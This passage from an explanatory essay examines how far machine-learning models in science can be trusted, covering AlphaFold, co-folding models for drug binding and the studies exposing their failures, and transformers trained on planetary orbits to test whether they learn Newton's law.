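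To test this prediction, the team grew *E. coli* in the presence of enterololin until resistant bacteria appeared, then sequenced their DNA. If the drug acts on LolCDE, the mutations that protect the bacteria should tend to lie in the genes for those proteins, and most of them did. Other experiments also supported the prediction. The model could not explain its output, but it helped the researchers find an explanation of how the drug works, which they then established through experiments. This is one successful case, however, and a count of how often such predictions fail would be more informative.

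When the enterololin paper appeared in October 2025, none of these three antibiotics had reached human trials, although halicin had cured mice more than five years earlier. Enterololin worked in mice only alongside a second substance that helps it get into the bacteria, and a company that Stokes founded was trying to develop it into a drug for people. The networks made it much faster to find a molecule that kills bacteria in a dish, but that first step was never the slowest or most expensive part of making a drug. Any of the three would still have to go through the same staged trials as aspirin's successors, with the same risk of failure.

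## Protein structures: a success and its limits

DiffDock, the model that predicted where enterololin attaches, needs the protein's shape as an input. Measuring that shape takes months or years of laboratory work. By 2021 researchers had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, while gene sequencing had given them the amino-acid sequences of billions (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, but calculating the shape by simulating the physics is too slow. DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, instead built a neural network, AlphaFold 2, and trained it on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

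### Clues from evolution

Two amino acids that sit far apart on the chain can touch once the protein has folded. If a mutation makes one bigger, the two may no longer fit together unless the other becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together over millions of years. *Starting at Go*, an account of how machine learning took over the field, says that researchers turned to such statistical clues around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy.

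Suppose a biologist lines up the same protein from 1,000 species and finds that whenever position 20 has a large amino acid, position 85 has a small one, and vice versa. She can guess that the two positions are close together in the folded protein without calculating any of the forces between them. With enough such pairs, few shapes will fit them all.

AlphaFold 2 starts from the same kind of evidence. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, and looks for measured structures of related proteins to use as templates. It then builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. The network passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and this table in 48 successive blocks. Many of the updates involve three positions at once, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A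 final stage starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and turns each one until they form a three-dimensional structure. The network takes this result as a new input and repeats the process a few times.

During training, DeepMind's engineers adjusted the network to bring its predicted atom positions closer to the measured ones. They built the geometry into the design, but the network had to learn from examples which arrangements of amino acids occur in nature. A conventional physics program runs only at the end. It moves the atoms slightly to remove impossible bonds, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

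The method depends on related sequences, so its accuracy falls substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 of them. Sequences beyond the first 100 or so make little difference. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs related sequences to find the rough shape but can refine it largely without them.

### A blind competition

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a competition held every two years since 1994. The organisers look for laboratories that have recently measured a protein's structure but not released it, or are about to measure one. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that they send the sequences to the competing teams, which typically have three weeks to return their predictions. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the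 2020 round, describe CASP as doubly blind, because the teams don't know the structures and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging.

This test is prospective and is run by people other than the developers. A team can't tune its model to the answers, drop hard cases without saying so, or train on the test proteins, even by accident. The organisers also choose difficult proteins, so a randomly chosen, newly measured structure would usually be easier to predict than those in the test.

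To score a prediction, assessors lay it over the measured structure as closely as possible. One common measure of the remaining error is the root-mean-square deviation,

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N],

where d₁ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the first atom, and so on for all N atoms. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the runner-up. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of amino acids in each case. Some of those are artefacts of the experiment, but others are real mistakes.

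CASP used only 87 protein sections in this comparison, so DeepMind also tested the network on proteins that laboratories added to the archive after the network's training data ended. For 3,144 chains with no close relative among the training structures, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. The network had clearly learned something that applied to unfamiliar proteins, at least natural ones.

AlphaFold 2 also outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score is a prediction of how well the distances from that amino acid to its neighbours will match the measured ones. DeepMind compared the average score of each of 10,795 newer chains with its actual accuracy on the same scale, and the best-fitting line was

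actual accuracy = 0.997 × predicted accuracy − 1.17.

A chain with a confidence score of 90 therefore has an actual accuracy of about 88.6 on average. Individual chains can differ somewhat from this average (the correlation is 0.76), but the scores are well calibrated for the kinds of natural proteins that laboratories measure. Biologists can use them to see which parts of a prediction to distrust, which users of Google's flu estimates could not do.

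### A first guess that experiments can correct

Laboratories soon used the predictions to help measure structures. A crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein and records how they scatter, but the recording lacks part of the information she needs to calculate the structure. She can fill the gap with a rough model, such as a predicted structure, and adjust it until it agrees with her data. If the prediction is badly wrong, it will usually fail to fit, and she will have lost some time. Researchers use predictions in a similar way to interpret blurred images from electron microscopes. They also use them to decide which part of a protein to produce for an experiment.

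In these uses, an error does little harm and is found quickly, as with the antibiotics. Biologists have more reason to be careful when they don't test a prediction by experiment. Jumper and colleagues warn that AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with chains unlike their own. It also outputs the structure most likely to appear in the archive, although some proteins switch between several shapes.

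### From proteins to drugs

A drug usually works by attaching to a protein, typically in a pocket on its surface. Chemists call the attached molecule a ligand. For decades they have predicted its position by docking, in which a program tries the ligand in many positions on a protein of known shape and scores each one with approximate physics. Several newer models, including AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, predict the structure of the protein and the ligand together, an approach called co-folding. The user supplies the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. Most of these models start with randomly placed atoms and move them step by step into a plausible arrangement.

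On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, the usual threshold for success, compared with 38% for DiffDock. When the binding pocket was specified, AlphaFold 3 reached 93% and a popular docking program about 60%. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, cite these results as the reason for their study. Jacobs (2025) reports in *AI models for drug design fail in physics* that Markus Lill, who leads the group at the University of Basel, found the success rate puzzling because the models had only about 100,000 measured protein-ligand structures to learn from. Evolutionary data is also less useful for this task, because a synthetic drug did not evolve alongside the protein and related sequences therefore contain no record of the two adapting to each other.

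### Pockets that should no longer bind

Masters and colleagues changed proteins so that the ligand should no longer fit, then checked whether the models predicted a different position for it. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the binding pocket hold it in place. The team replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP, in three different ways.

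In one version, every replacement was glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that grip the ATP. In another, the team used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. For the last version, they replaced each amino acid with one as unlike it as possible, measuring the difference as

d = √[(Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²],

where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of those differences. Small alanine became bulky tryptophan, for example, and positively charged lysine became glycine.

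The team also ran a detailed physical simulation of each version. The simulation made the ligand more likely to enter and leave the pocket, and estimated how often it would be bound.

| Amino acids in the CDK2 pocket | ATP bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | All found the right pocket and position, with errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) |
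| All glycine | 42% | All kept ATP in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP inside the pocket; the other two adapted somewhat but still favoured it |
| Replaced by opposites | 0% | All kept ATP in the pocket, in a similar position |

The glycine version is weak evidence against the models because the simulation suggests that ATP could still bind fairly often. ATP also touches the protein's backbone, which the change left intact, and can easily enter the empty pocket. The other two versions are much stronger evidence. Some of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

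The training data for all four models included CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test on MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule, a structure that was in none of the training data. Three of the models placed the molecule correctly in the original protein and in almost the same place after every change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom did not place it correctly even in the original protein.

Altering the ligand gave more mixed results. The team capped the oxygen-containing groups of glucose in an enzyme's pocket one by one with methyl groups, which take up space and prevent the bonds that hold glucose in place. Chai-1 moved the molecule out after the first cap, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 kept it close to the pocket even when it was fully capped. Chai-1 seems to have responded too early, because in the team's simulation glucose was bound 81% of the time with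 one cap and only 6% with two. Masters and colleagues nonetheless credit Chai-1 with responding as expected. They also replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out once it had three positive charges, and the other two models barely moved it.

The most likely explanation is that the model's inputs barely change. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects a search for related sequences, so the model receives nearly the same alignment and templates as before, and most of that information still describes a protein that binds ATP. Like the hospital mark in the X-ray example, the overall sequence is a useful cue that can fail. It is a good guide to where ligands sit in natural proteins, but not after someone alters the pocket.

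### How far the result goes

In the published reviews of *Investigating Whether Deep Learning Models for Co-Folding Learn the Physics*, the chemist Carlos Outeiral called an early version "at best a compilation of two case studies" and asked for a much larger test. Masters and colleagues then applied the three pocket changes to 285 protein-ligand complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. The team found no property of the protein or the ligand that showed in advance which predictions would not change.

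Another reviewer pointed out that developers built these models for pairs already known to bind, so their failure to recognise non-binders is unsurprising. This criticism is fair, and it limits what the study shows about ordinary use. It also means a chemist can't treat a neat prediction as evidence that a molecule binds.

A third reviewer noted that in the original cases, AlphaFold 3's confidence was above 90 for the unaltered proteins and below 90 for the altered ones, which could have warned users. In the larger test, confidence scores did not flag every failure. Among complexes with a score above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original place after the pocket was disrupted, compared with 78% when it was intact.

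The same reviewer asked for experimental evidence that the changes weaken binding. Masters and colleagues had simulations for a few systems, but no laboratory measurements of the altered proteins. They also tried two quicker physical methods and found them unreliable. One gave the pocket full of phenylalanine a better score for binding ATP than the natural pocket. The other, ordinary docking, also put several altered ligands close to their original positions. A quick physical calculation is therefore a poor safeguard against a co-folding error, and the simulations that seem to work are too slow to run on every prediction.

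### Proteins with 40% of their amino acids changed

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3's predictions change when the protein itself is damaged. They took 200 proteins absent from the model's training data and replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids in each. They chose replacements that should be as disruptive as possible, such as a large water-loving amino acid in place of a small oily one. They concentrated these near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to form the protein's core.

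The researchers compared structures using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and exceeds 0.5 when two structures have broadly the same fold. When they replaced 40% of the amino acids in single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold on average. It also did so for more than 40% of proteins with several chains, although the predicted contacts between chains changed after far fewer replacements. The predicted folds of single chains also mostly stayed the same when the researchers deleted 10% of the amino acids.

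Proteins with "the same fold" can still differ considerably in detail, and the local arrangement of atoms did change more than the overall shape. No one made the altered proteins in a laboratory, either. Natural relatives can share a fold even when most of their amino acids differ, but natural selection has removed the changes that would have ruined them. Feldman and colleagues deliberately chose damaging changes, so it is very unlikely that most of the 200 proteins would keep their fold.

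For 15 other proteins, earlier experiments had identified regions where mutations can make the protein switch to a different fold. The team mutated those regions, and AlphaFold 3's predictions again changed little until the mutations reached the 40% level. Its average confidence across the main set of 200 proteins was still 0.62 with a fifth of the amino acids replaced, just above the 0.6 that users commonly take as high.

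ESMFold, a model that uses no aligned relatives, changed its predictions much sooner, mostly between the 20% and 40% levels. This is consistent with the idea that the relatives keep AlphaFold 3's prediction from changing, though Feldman and colleagues list other possible causes, including training data that consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins. ESMFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on natural proteins, and nobody knows whether the new structures it predicts for the altered proteins are correct. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, a separate 2026 study of nanobodies (small antibodies), found that heavy mutation of the main binding loop also often left AlphaFold 3's predicted structure close to the original.

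Feldman and colleagues also criticize the confidence scores for a fault that has little effect on accuracy. AlphaFold 3 usually produces five candidate structures, and the one it ranked first was the most accurate only about 25% of the time, when chance would give 20%. But picking the wrong candidate lowered the TM-score by an average of only 0.01, presumably because the five tend to be so similar. The scores are better at separating well-predicted proteins from badly predicted ones. They also tend to be higher when the training archive contains a similar structure, so they partly measure how familiar a structure is.

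### Distance from the training data

Drug designers rarely fill a pocket with phenylalanine. They do often work on molecules and proteins unlike any in the archive, and Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, measured what happens then. They collected 2,600 protein-ligand complexes that became public after the training data of four co-folding models ended. For each one they searched the older archive for the most similar complex, with similarity defined as

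similarity = share of the pocket in common × overlap of the two ligands in place.

For example, if two complexes share 80% of the pocket and their ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40%. A high value requires similar ligands positioned similarly in similar pockets.

Accuracy fell for all four models as similarity decreased. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters, a drug-discovery scientist, describes the decline as almost linear. The models usually found the right pocket even in unfamiliar cases, but made errors in how they placed the ligand inside it. They did better with molecules that occur in many different proteins, such as relatives of ATP, which suggests that more varied data would help.

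Simply adding recent data may not improve predictions for unfamiliar cases. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, was trained on over 25,000 more structures from nearly two additional years. This made more of the test cases familiar but did not seem to improve results on the unfamiliar ones. Another version of Boltz-1 uses physical rules to steer atoms away from impossible positions. It produced far fewer overlapping atoms, but its accuracy still fell as test cases became less similar to the training data.

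This helps to explain the high benchmark scores. Developers commonly train on structures released before a certain date and test on later ones, which protects against leaks only if the later structures are really different. Laboratories often release new structures that closely resemble old ones, and Walters found eight in a widely used benchmark that were nearly identical to structures from before the cut-off.

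Even when a structure is in the training data, a model may misplace its ligand if the archive has many more examples of ligands bound elsewhere on the protein. Some proteins have a second, less-studied pocket away from the main one, and a drug that attaches there can change how the protein works. Walters describes a study in which Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca looked at 16 proteins with a known ligand in each kind of pocket. When Walters repeated the study with Boltz-1, the model placed most of the main-pocket ligands well, but usually placed the second-pocket ligands more than 10 Å from their correct positions. According to Nittinger, co-folding models often put second-pocket ligands in the main pocket, which is where most of the archive's ligands for these proteins are.

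### A fairer trial on a coronavirus protein

The best evidence for co-folding comes from Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes Covid-19 and a possible target for antiviral drugs. A team at the University of California, San Francisco had measured the structures of about 1,000 molecules bound to Mac1 and published only some of them. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 551 of the unpublished structures, 489 of them clear enough to judge a prediction by. The test was not strictly prospective, because the team had measured the structures before it ran the models, but the models could not have learned from them.

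AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. The docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%, although it was given a measured structure of the protein and the others had only the sequence. One reviewer objected that the team had docked every ligand into just one of the dozens of available protein structures, and that the choice of structure strongly affects the results. The team replied that any drug project has to choose a structure and that they had aimed for reasonable conditions rather than optimal ones. Docking might do better with several structures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

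The models were much worse at predicting how the protein changes shape around a ligand, which docking into a rigid protein can't do. In 19 of the measured structures, a piece of the backbone had flipped, and AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these flips. In another 20, a loop had swung open by about 8 Å, and it predicted none of them. It also predicted the flip in eight cases where it hadn't happened. In most of these cases, it still put the ligand in roughly the right place. In the public reviews of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, the team calls this "somewhat unsettling" and suggests that the models rely on a few familiar contacts between ligand and protein without modelling the physics of the whole complex.

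Kim and colleagues found no meaningful link between accuracy and how chemically similar a ligand was to earlier ones. Škrinjar and colleagues measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other molecules were public before the models' training cutoff, and all the new ligands sit in the same pocket. A chemically new molecule that binds there in the usual way would count as familiar on Škrinjar's measure. The Mac1 result is therefore good evidence about new molecules in a well-studied pocket, but weak evidence about new pockets.

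### Finding a drug and improving one

Every Mac1 ligand in that test was known to bind, but at the start of a drug search, chemists have to find the few molecules that bind among millions that don't. Kim and colleagues therefore evaluated the methods on molecules that earlier docking searches had selected for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling binders from non-binders.

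| Target protein | Molecules tested | Docking | Boltz-2 binding strength | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score was close to useless for this purpose on two of the three proteins, which might be expected because the score is meant to judge positions. Boltz-2, which has a separate part that predicts how strongly a molecule binds, did about as well as docking overall. The comparison somewhat favours docking, because docking had originally picked most of the molecules. But docking is also thousands of times faster, which matters when a search covers a billion molecules.

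For the 202 Mac1 molecules with full measurements, Boltz-2's raw estimates of binding strength were less accurate than a constant guess. Their average error was about 1.6 kilocalories per mole, whereas giving every molecule the average measured value would have produced an error of 0.93. After the team used the measurements themselves to correct Boltz-2's scale, the error fell to about 0.7. The model was therefore fairly good at ranking the molecules, but a chemist would need measurements on the same protein to correct its raw estimates before using them.

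A sensible approach is to search with docking and use co-folding later, to suggest how a confirmed binder sits in a familiar pocket. Walters uses co-folding this way. Many laboratory tests can show that a molecule binds, but few can show where. A chemist can use the predicted position to choose which amino acid to mutate to check the binding site. That experiment is still necessary because AlphaFold 3 is wrong about three times in ten, even on Mac1.

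The evidence does not support using AlphaFold 3 to judge whether a patient's mutation has damaged a protein, since it may predict much the same structure with or without the mutation. Some protein design programs also repeatedly alter a sequence and use an AlphaFold-type model to check whether the structure has improved. This works poorly if the predicted structure barely changes. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing AlphaFold 3's predictions with ESMFold's as a quick check and, for small sequence changes, also using models trained on measurements of protein stability.

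Co-folding also lacks an established blind competition as large as the one that made AlphaFold 2 credible. CASP added a pilot contest for protein-ligand complexes in 2022, and drug companies supplied unreleased structures for the next round. Škrinjar and colleagues say there were too few of these structures, and too many with close relatives in the archive, to determine how well the deep-learning methods work. Most of those methods did not take part.

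## Planetary orbits: does an accurate model contain the law?

When AlphaFold 3 kept ligands in ruined pockets, critics could still dispute the verdict, because nobody had measured the altered proteins. Planets allow a cleaner test. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict positions very well without knowing why. Later that century Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force,

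F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Many developers of foundation models for science hope that a network trained only to predict will make the same step from pattern to law. With simulated planets researchers can check, because they put the law into the simulation themselves.

### A transformer trained on orbits

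In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each record. Transformers usually work with a fixed vocabulary, so the team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word.

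The transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved. At a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The team next fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces, which means they trained it a little further on this new task. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data, to find what law the transformer's outputs followed. They repeated the search on five samples of systems.

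| Sample | Formula that best fitted the transformer's forces |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Their exact forms probably mean little, since a search for formulas will return something odd when the numbers follow no simple rule. But the search itself works. It found Newton's law in all five samples when the team ran it on the outputs of a crude method that looked up the two most similar cases by their true masses, positions and velocities.

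The task was easier for that comparison method because it received the masses directly. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the positions alone don't determine the full force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the transformer only had to account for distance. They trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its forces followed m₁ / eʳ, which at least shrinks with distance but is still wrong.

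In a smaller experiment, the team gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions along five orbits and a few of the forces. Most of their guesses for the remaining forces were poor. The team didn't tell the models that they were predicting forces, and all three models are now old, so this is weak evidence about language models in general.

### The inductive bias probe

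The force test covers only one quantity, and Vafa and colleagues wanted a general way to test whether a model has absorbed a theory. They started from the fact that many rules can fit a small dataset. Anything that learns from the dataset must therefore favour some of those rules over others when it extrapolates. This preference is its inductive bias. A model that had absorbed Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on masses, relative positions and velocities, since nothing else matters in that theory.

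To run the probe, a tester first chooses a candidate theory, which assigns every input x to a state φ(x). She invents many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. She then fits a fresh copy of the model to each dataset D and records its predictions m_D(x) for other inputs. She doesn't mark these right or wrong, because the theory may allow several ways to extrapolate. Instead she compares predictions for pairs of inputs, x and x′, using two measures:

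R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

P is a probability over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is how often two inputs in different states get different predictions. A tester needs both, because a model that gives the same answer to everything has a perfect R-IB.

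In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains the simplest case with a frog that moves along a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" at each turn. Suppose the frog starts on pad 1 and a tester uses four sequences of calls. "Right" and "right, stay" end on pad 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" end on pad 3. The tester tosses a coin to label each of these two pads 0 or 1. The label is a for pad 2 and b for pad 3. She shows the model the labels for "right" and "right, right, stay", then collects its predictions for all four sequences.

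| What the model goes by | Right | Right, stay | Right, right | Right, right, stay | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frog's pad | a | a | b | b | 1 | 0.5 |
| The last call | a | b | a | b | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (always answers a) | a | a | a | a | 1 | 0 |

The first two models both fit the labels they saw, so a check on those labels would not distinguish them. Because the coin tosses agree half the time, the model that goes by the last call gives two sequences ending on the same pad the same prediction only half the time. Of its four pairs from different pads, two always match and two match half the time, so the average match rate is 75% and the D-IB is 0.25. Even the model that goes by the pad gets a D-IB of only 0.5, again because the coins often agree. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

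Forces and positions are continuous, so for the orbits the team tested for similar predictions instead of identical ones, and compared the transformer with a method that was given the true state. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. It often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Lily pads and Othello

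The networks scored well on the probe with two or three lily pads, but their scores fell as the number of pads grew. With five pads, R-IB ranged from 0.48 for the transformer to 0.78 for an older design, although all five types of network always predicted a legal move.

The team also trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The transformer's first choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB 0.62. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score.

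A further test suggests why. All five networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for other pairs of different boards. It was trained to predict moves, which a network can do without keeping track of every disc.

Networks with low probe scores can still have learned something useful. After both transformers were fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the one with earlier Othello training was right 95.6% of the time and the one without it 75.4%. Across the networks, higher probe scores went with better results on tasks of this sort, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task. The probe therefore measures something narrower than whether a model's training will help with a new problem.

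### How a transformer came to learn ellipses, then forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to how Vafa's team set up the transformer, and made three changes.

Liu and colleagues first replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. A transformer treats each bin as a word in its vocabulary and starts with a random list of numbers for each one, so it has to learn from examples which bins are close together. The transformer that Vafa's team had released had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from its list of numbers, they could account for 86% of the variation, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurry clumps. Gravity depends on distance, which a network cannot calculate well from inaccurate positions. Using fewer bins also helped, but it made the predictions coarser.

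To forecast a whole orbit in continuous coordinates, the network must use each prediction as an input for the next, so small errors build up. Some simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away as a result. Bins limit this problem because they restrict every prediction to a fixed set of values. The team therefore added random noise to the past positions during training while still training the network to predict the correct next position, which taught it to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse on large training sets, which may be why Vafa's team preferred bins after trying continuous coordinates.

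The resulting network had learned Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues used linear probing, which tests whether a quantity can be calculated as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. These sums accounted for 99.8% of the variation (R² = 0.998) in the measurements that define an ellipse, such as its length and width, and about 90% of the variation in the gravitational force.

The last change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions instead of 100. In Newton's mechanics, over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

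r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + a × (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term adds the bend caused by gravity, where a is the acceleration, or force divided by mass. A network given a hundred past positions can fit a curve and continue it, but with only two, the obvious way to predict well is to work out the acceleration. As expected, the R² for forces rose to 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

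The network that had learned ellipses made the better long-range forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. A researcher who chose between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented forces less well. In this case, at least, accurate prediction does not show that a model has learned the mechanism. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that training rewards accurate outputs, whether or not the model has found the true mechanism.

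In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu doesn't consider the ellipses a failure. People can predict the flight of a ball without Newton's equations, and when a model has only one task, several theories may work equally well. He suggests training on more varied tasks. Ellipses are no use for chaotic motion, but Newton's mechanics covers both chaotic motion and elliptical orbits.

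Liu and colleagues showed that someone who knows the formula for gravity can find the force inside the network. This is narrower than showing that a transformer learned Newton's law. Every orbit in the experiment had the same central mass, so the network, unlike Vafa's transformer, never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also didn't run Vafa's probe on their networks, and their result doesn't show that the network would use the force on a new task.

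### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that a transformer trained on varied orbits already contains something close to the force and that fine-tuning destroys it. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its internal values. On 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data, the probe's output correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe applied to the raw positions and 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned network.

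Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That was true of the test on our own solar system, but Vafa's team reports that the stars varied in mass in the systems behind the five strange formulas, so narrow data can hardly be the whole explanation.

The physics that Internò and colleagues recovered is also only approximate. The probe's forces were off by 24.5% on average, and the formula fitted to them was 1/r² plus a leftover term. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that the transformer had learned nothing about gravity. The same paper shows that fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making a poor model look as if it had learned the physics. In a simulation of exploding stars that none of the networks predicted well, full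 fine-tuning raised the correlation with the gas's internal energy from about 0.2 to 0.71.

These findings are compatible with Vafa's. A network may hold information that ordinary fine-tuning fails to use. Most people adapt a foundation model to a new task by fine-tuning it, so they get the wrong forces whether or not the network holds that information.

### When nobody knows the law

All three teams already knew the law they were testing for. Vafa's probe requires a theory to test against, a limitation the paper acknowledges, and a linear probe can find only a quantity that someone has thought to look for. A biologist who wanted to run either test on a model of gene responses would have no equation to use in place of Newton's.

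The fixes depend on prior knowledge too. *From Kepler to Newton* says in its abstract that its assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That is fair for continuous coordinates and noise, which would suit many problems, but less convincing for the limit of two positions, which the team chose because Newton's equation needs exactly two. A cell's response may depend on what happened to it hours earlier, and a model that saw only the last two measurements would miss that. Vafa told MIT that models deserve more trust on problems where the truth is unknown if they do well where it is known. They probably deserve a little more, but the setting that produced forces in Liu's experiment was specific to planets.

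Researchers can still run some checks without knowing the law. They can see whether a model contradicts itself. Vafa's five formulas cannot all be right, and recognizing this does not require knowing Newton's law. Researchers can also change the system in a way whose effect is clear without a full theory, as chemists did when they filled a protein's binding pocket. They can also check whether a model's predictions depend on the choice of units, since a physical law must give the same answer in metres or feet. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) reports that foundation models for tables of data interpolate physical measurements well but show no sign of using this property.

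We can also check whether the data contain enough information to identify the law. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) gives the example of a planet on a circular orbit. Either gravity or a spring whose pull is proportional to distance could produce exactly the same orbit. If both forces equal 1 at distance 1, then at distance 2 gravity is 1/4 and the spring's pull is 2. Observing a second orbit at that distance would therefore show which force is acting, but more observations of the first would not.

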